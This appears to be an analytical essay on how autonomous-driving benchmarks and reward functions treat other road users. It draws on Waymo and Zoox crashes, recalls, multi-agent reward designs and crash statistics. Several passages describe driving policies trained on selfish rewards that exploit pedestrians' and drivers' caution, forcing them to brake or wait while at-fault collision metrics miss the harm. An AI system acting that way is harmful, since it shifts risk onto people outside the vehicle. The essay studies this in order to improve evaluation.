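nuPlan and BehaviorBench penalize only at-fault collisions. This makes sense in replay, but on the road it can leave unpenalized crashes that more considerate driving would have avoided.

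Suppose a car with right of way approaches a side road at 15 m/s, and a driver pulls out 20 m ahead without looking. The car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 23.3 m to stop, so it hits the other car at about 6 m/s. If it had slowed to 12 m/s when it saw someone waiting at the junction, it would have needed only 15.6 m. Now suppose two fleets each pass such junctions a million times, and one waiting driver in 10,000 pulls out. The fleet that keeps its speed has 100 crashes. The fleet that slows down has none of these, but suppose 20 drivers rear-end its cars because they didn't expect them to slow down.

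The faster fleet has 100 crashes and the slower one has 20. Neither fleet is at fault in any of them, because another driver broke the rules every time. A benchmark that combines at-fault collisions with progress would therefore score the faster fleet higher.

Counting every crash has a drawback too, because it penalizes a car for being hit while stopped at a red light. Another approach is to ask whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash, but the answer depends on how long before the crash the comparison starts.

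On January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Investigators are asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions, a broader question than whether it braked in time.

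Waymo argued that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison begins too late. Waymo's model of an attentive human driver, NIEON, estimates how soon a person would react once the conflict is visible, but not whether they would already have slowed down on seeing a school and a row of double-parked cars. Koopman makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver might have expected the door to open if someone had just parked.

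Waymo (2026) described a broader model, the Reference Driver, which treats human driving as an attempt to minimize surprise. It simulates how a careful and competent driver updates beliefs, copes with uncertainty about other people's intentions, and chooses between braking and swerving. Whether this answers Koopman depends on whether the simulated driver slows down for the double-parked cars before anyone steps out. That would set a higher standard than NIEON, whereas a driver that only picks a better emergency manoeuvre would start responding as late as NIEON does.

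### Making other people brake

Human drivers influence one another all the time. They edge forward to show that they want to go, and they join a queue by making someone else wait a moment. A car that never did this would arguably be unusual, and it would delay everybody behind it. Sadigh and colleagues designed their planner to use this kind of influence.

The opposing view is that a car can benefit from other people's caution while they bear much of the risk. In the merge table, if 99.2 per cent of through drivers yield, the merging car gains an average of about 0.19 points per merge by going instead of waiting. The through drivers lose about 0.81 points, nearly all of it from crashes. A policy trained only on the merging car's reward will go, even though the two drivers' combined score would be higher if it waited.

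If the reward gave both drivers' outcomes equal weight, going would be worthwhile only if fewer than one driver in 202 failed to yield, compared with one in 101 under the selfish reward. The car could still influence others by going where almost everyone makes room willingly, but the highest acceptable rate of drivers failing to yield would be half as high.

Much of the dispute is about what happens when the other driver doesn't respond. A car can request room by moving to the edge of its lane while it can still pull back, and a driver who is looking at a phone loses nothing by missing the request. If the car instead pulls out so late that the driver behind has to brake, that driver's safety depends on braking in time. Both manoeuvres may produce the same gap, and a score based on collisions and progress would rate them the same whenever the driver was attentive.

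Pedestrians have far more to lose in a collision than the people in the car, so they will give way even to a car that is only slightly likely to keep going. A policy rewarded only for its own progress could learn to approach crossings as if it might not stop. It would rarely hit anyone, and the count of at-fault collisions would not measure how many people it had made wait or step back.

### Rewards that count other drivers

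Toghi and colleagues give each automated car the reward

R = λ_E · own driving + λ_C · other automated cars + λ_S · human drivers

where each λ is a weight. The first two parts depend on measures such as speed and distance travelled. In the human part, each driver's speed counts for less the further away that driver is, and there is a bonus of 1 if the merging vehicle gets onto the motorway.

The researchers arranged the traffic so that the merging vehicle could not get in if only one automated car gave way. When the merging vehicle was automated and the other automated cars were rewarded only for their own outcomes, it failed in more than half of its attempts. Rewarding the automated cars for one another's outcomes let it merge almost every time. When a simulated human drove the merging vehicle, most attempts failed unless the automated cars were also rewarded for the human's outcome.

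Cars whose reward gave a high weight to human drivers slowed down and held back the traffic behind them to let the merging vehicle in. Cars with a lower weight braked at first, then sped up and passed the merging vehicle. A car with an altruistic reward can therefore still influence people, and may hold up several drivers to benefit another. Rule-based models, including IDM, controlled the simulated humans, so holding them back was safer than it might be with real people. In the most varied tests, 4.8 per cent of runs ended in a crash.

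The choice of outcome matters as much as its weight in the reward. A reward based on speed barely changes when a driver brakes hard in alarm and is back at full speed three seconds later. *CounterPlay*'s rule against retries that make another vehicle crash or leave the road catches some crashes that at-fault scoring misses, but it doesn't cover hard braking either. To discourage a policy from exploiting other people's caution, designers would need to penalize the braking it causes.

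### What developers say about assertive driving

Waymo has openly made its cars less deferential. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview, reporter Katherine Bindley said the cars used to always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn. Bindley also described cars that changed lanes without signalling, and one that police stopped after an illegal U-turn.

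Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal for *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The article also quotes a pedestrian who was caught off guard when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it.

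A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop follows a rule that other drivers know, which probably makes it easier to predict. A car that moves off close behind a pedestrian saves a second or two but relies on the pedestrian not turning back. Both behaviors can be called "assertive", but a developer could encourage one without the other. In its remarks, Waymo does not say whether engineers changed the reward, the planner or the model of other road users.

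Xiaomi's team presents some assertive driving as an improvement on human driving. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human driver hesitated or stayed stopped although the road ahead was clear, while the trained planner drove on smoothly. On that benchmark, the planner scores 92.5 for progress and the human 87.5. Some of the human's hesitation may well have been unnecessary, but a driver may also have been waiting to see whether a pedestrian on the kerb would cross. The score does not reflect the value of that caution if the pedestrian stayed put.

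PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company, which develops driving software for heavy trucks, extended self-play from cars on local streets to trucks on motorways. Vehicles on motorways travel at more varied speeds and have to plan merges further ahead. Engineers can create conflicts by, for example, commanding 60 per cent of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time. The truck's software learns from these encounters and from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. A separate safety layer checks several candidate paths for collisions before the truck follows one.

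PlusAI writes that it never programs politeness, and that its trucks learn to yield and wait for clearer gaps because this keeps everyone safer. It also warns that a cautious driver can be hit from behind for "breaking expectations". Both claims are plausible, but the company publishes no crash rates or comparison with a truck trained without self-play. The Tartu policy, which also learned among copies of itself, avoided collisions but often drove across in front of pedestrians. How courteous a policy becomes in self-play depends on the penalties each simulated driver receives. If a crash carries the same penalty for the simulated truck and the simulated car, the truck learns to be about as careful as the car. On a real motorway, the truck should be more careful than the car because the people in the car would suffer most in a crash.

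### Wrong predictions on public roads

Two recalls show how misjudging another road user's intention can lead to a bad decision. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. According to Zoox's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the defect arises when a vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At more than 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep coming, plan its path accordingly, and have too little time to respond when the vehicle stopped.

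The other driver was cautious, but the robotaxi's plan depended on the driver being pushy. Predicting that others will be pushy can therefore be as dangerous as predicting that they will yield, if the planner treats the prediction as certain. A planner that assigned some probability to each outcome could have slowed down until the driver's intention was clear. Zoox updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles within nine days.

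Waymo's recall in December 2025 concerned cars that stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it then classified some cars as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo counted 12 related citations and no collisions.

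The mistake came from trying to make way for the bus. The cars gave too much weight to the driver's presumed wish to move and too little to the children who might step out beside the bus. Waymo's remedy was to make staying stopped for a school bus take priority over clearing the way. In effect, this put a fixed priority above a judgement about intentions, as the 2016 design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does for collisions.

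Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, 2025. NHTSA has since opened a review of whether this remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after that date (NHTSA, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. The later incidents may have a different cause, or the remedy may have been incomplete.

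### Crash rates on public roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to the trade magazine Auto Service World, the study found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

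*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a rate 40 per cent below that of human drivers. This suggests that their caution does not often surprise people, since frequent surprises should raise that rate. Waymo's cars rear-ended others at a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Each rear-end collision between two human drivers involves one striking car and one struck car, so the two human rates should be about equal. If they are, a Waymo is hit from behind nearly seven times as often as it hits someone else from behind.

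That ratio would look excellent in a count of at-fault crashes. It also suggests that any remaining harm from caution would be found in crashes where someone hits a Waymo, though people also hit stationary cars at red lights. To tell which crashes caution contributed to, researchers would need to know how hard each Waymo was braking before it was hit and whether there was an obvious reason to brake.

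Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes regardless of fault and covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. These are its injury crash counts for some crash types, alongside the number expected for human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
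| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The large drop in crashes at intersections is the best evidence here that Waymo's cars negotiate safely with other road users, because intersections are where drivers most often have to settle who goes first. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least of the four crash types and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

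The comparison misses some of a car's influence on other drivers because it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo cuts in and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the crash does not count. Waymo applies this rule because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the danger that both Waymos and human-driven cars create for others without being hit. The human benchmark also excludes motorways, so the figures don't cover motorway merges or PlusAI's trucks.

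Public crash reports record the place, the damage and the injuries, but not how a system's developers modelled other road users in training. Crash outcomes also depend on the sensors, the maps, the planner and the choice of roads. Even a full description of the training traffic would not fully explain how a system responds to other road users, because it may model them differently when driving. *DriveZero*, for example, describes an optional search at driving time that assumes surrounding cars will keep their current acceleration and rate of turn, whatever traffic the policy trained in.

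Comparing one company's cars before and after a change is more promising, but still difficult. In December 2025, as the more assertive driving was drawing attention, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By June 2026 the figure was 95 per cent, so there is no sign that assertiveness made such crashes more common. But the later figure is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and Waymo changed much else over the same period. Hard braking by nearby drivers is far more frequent than serious injury, and the cars' sensors could record it. If Waymo published the rate of hard braking for each software release, researchers could check whether its cars save time by making other drivers brake hard.
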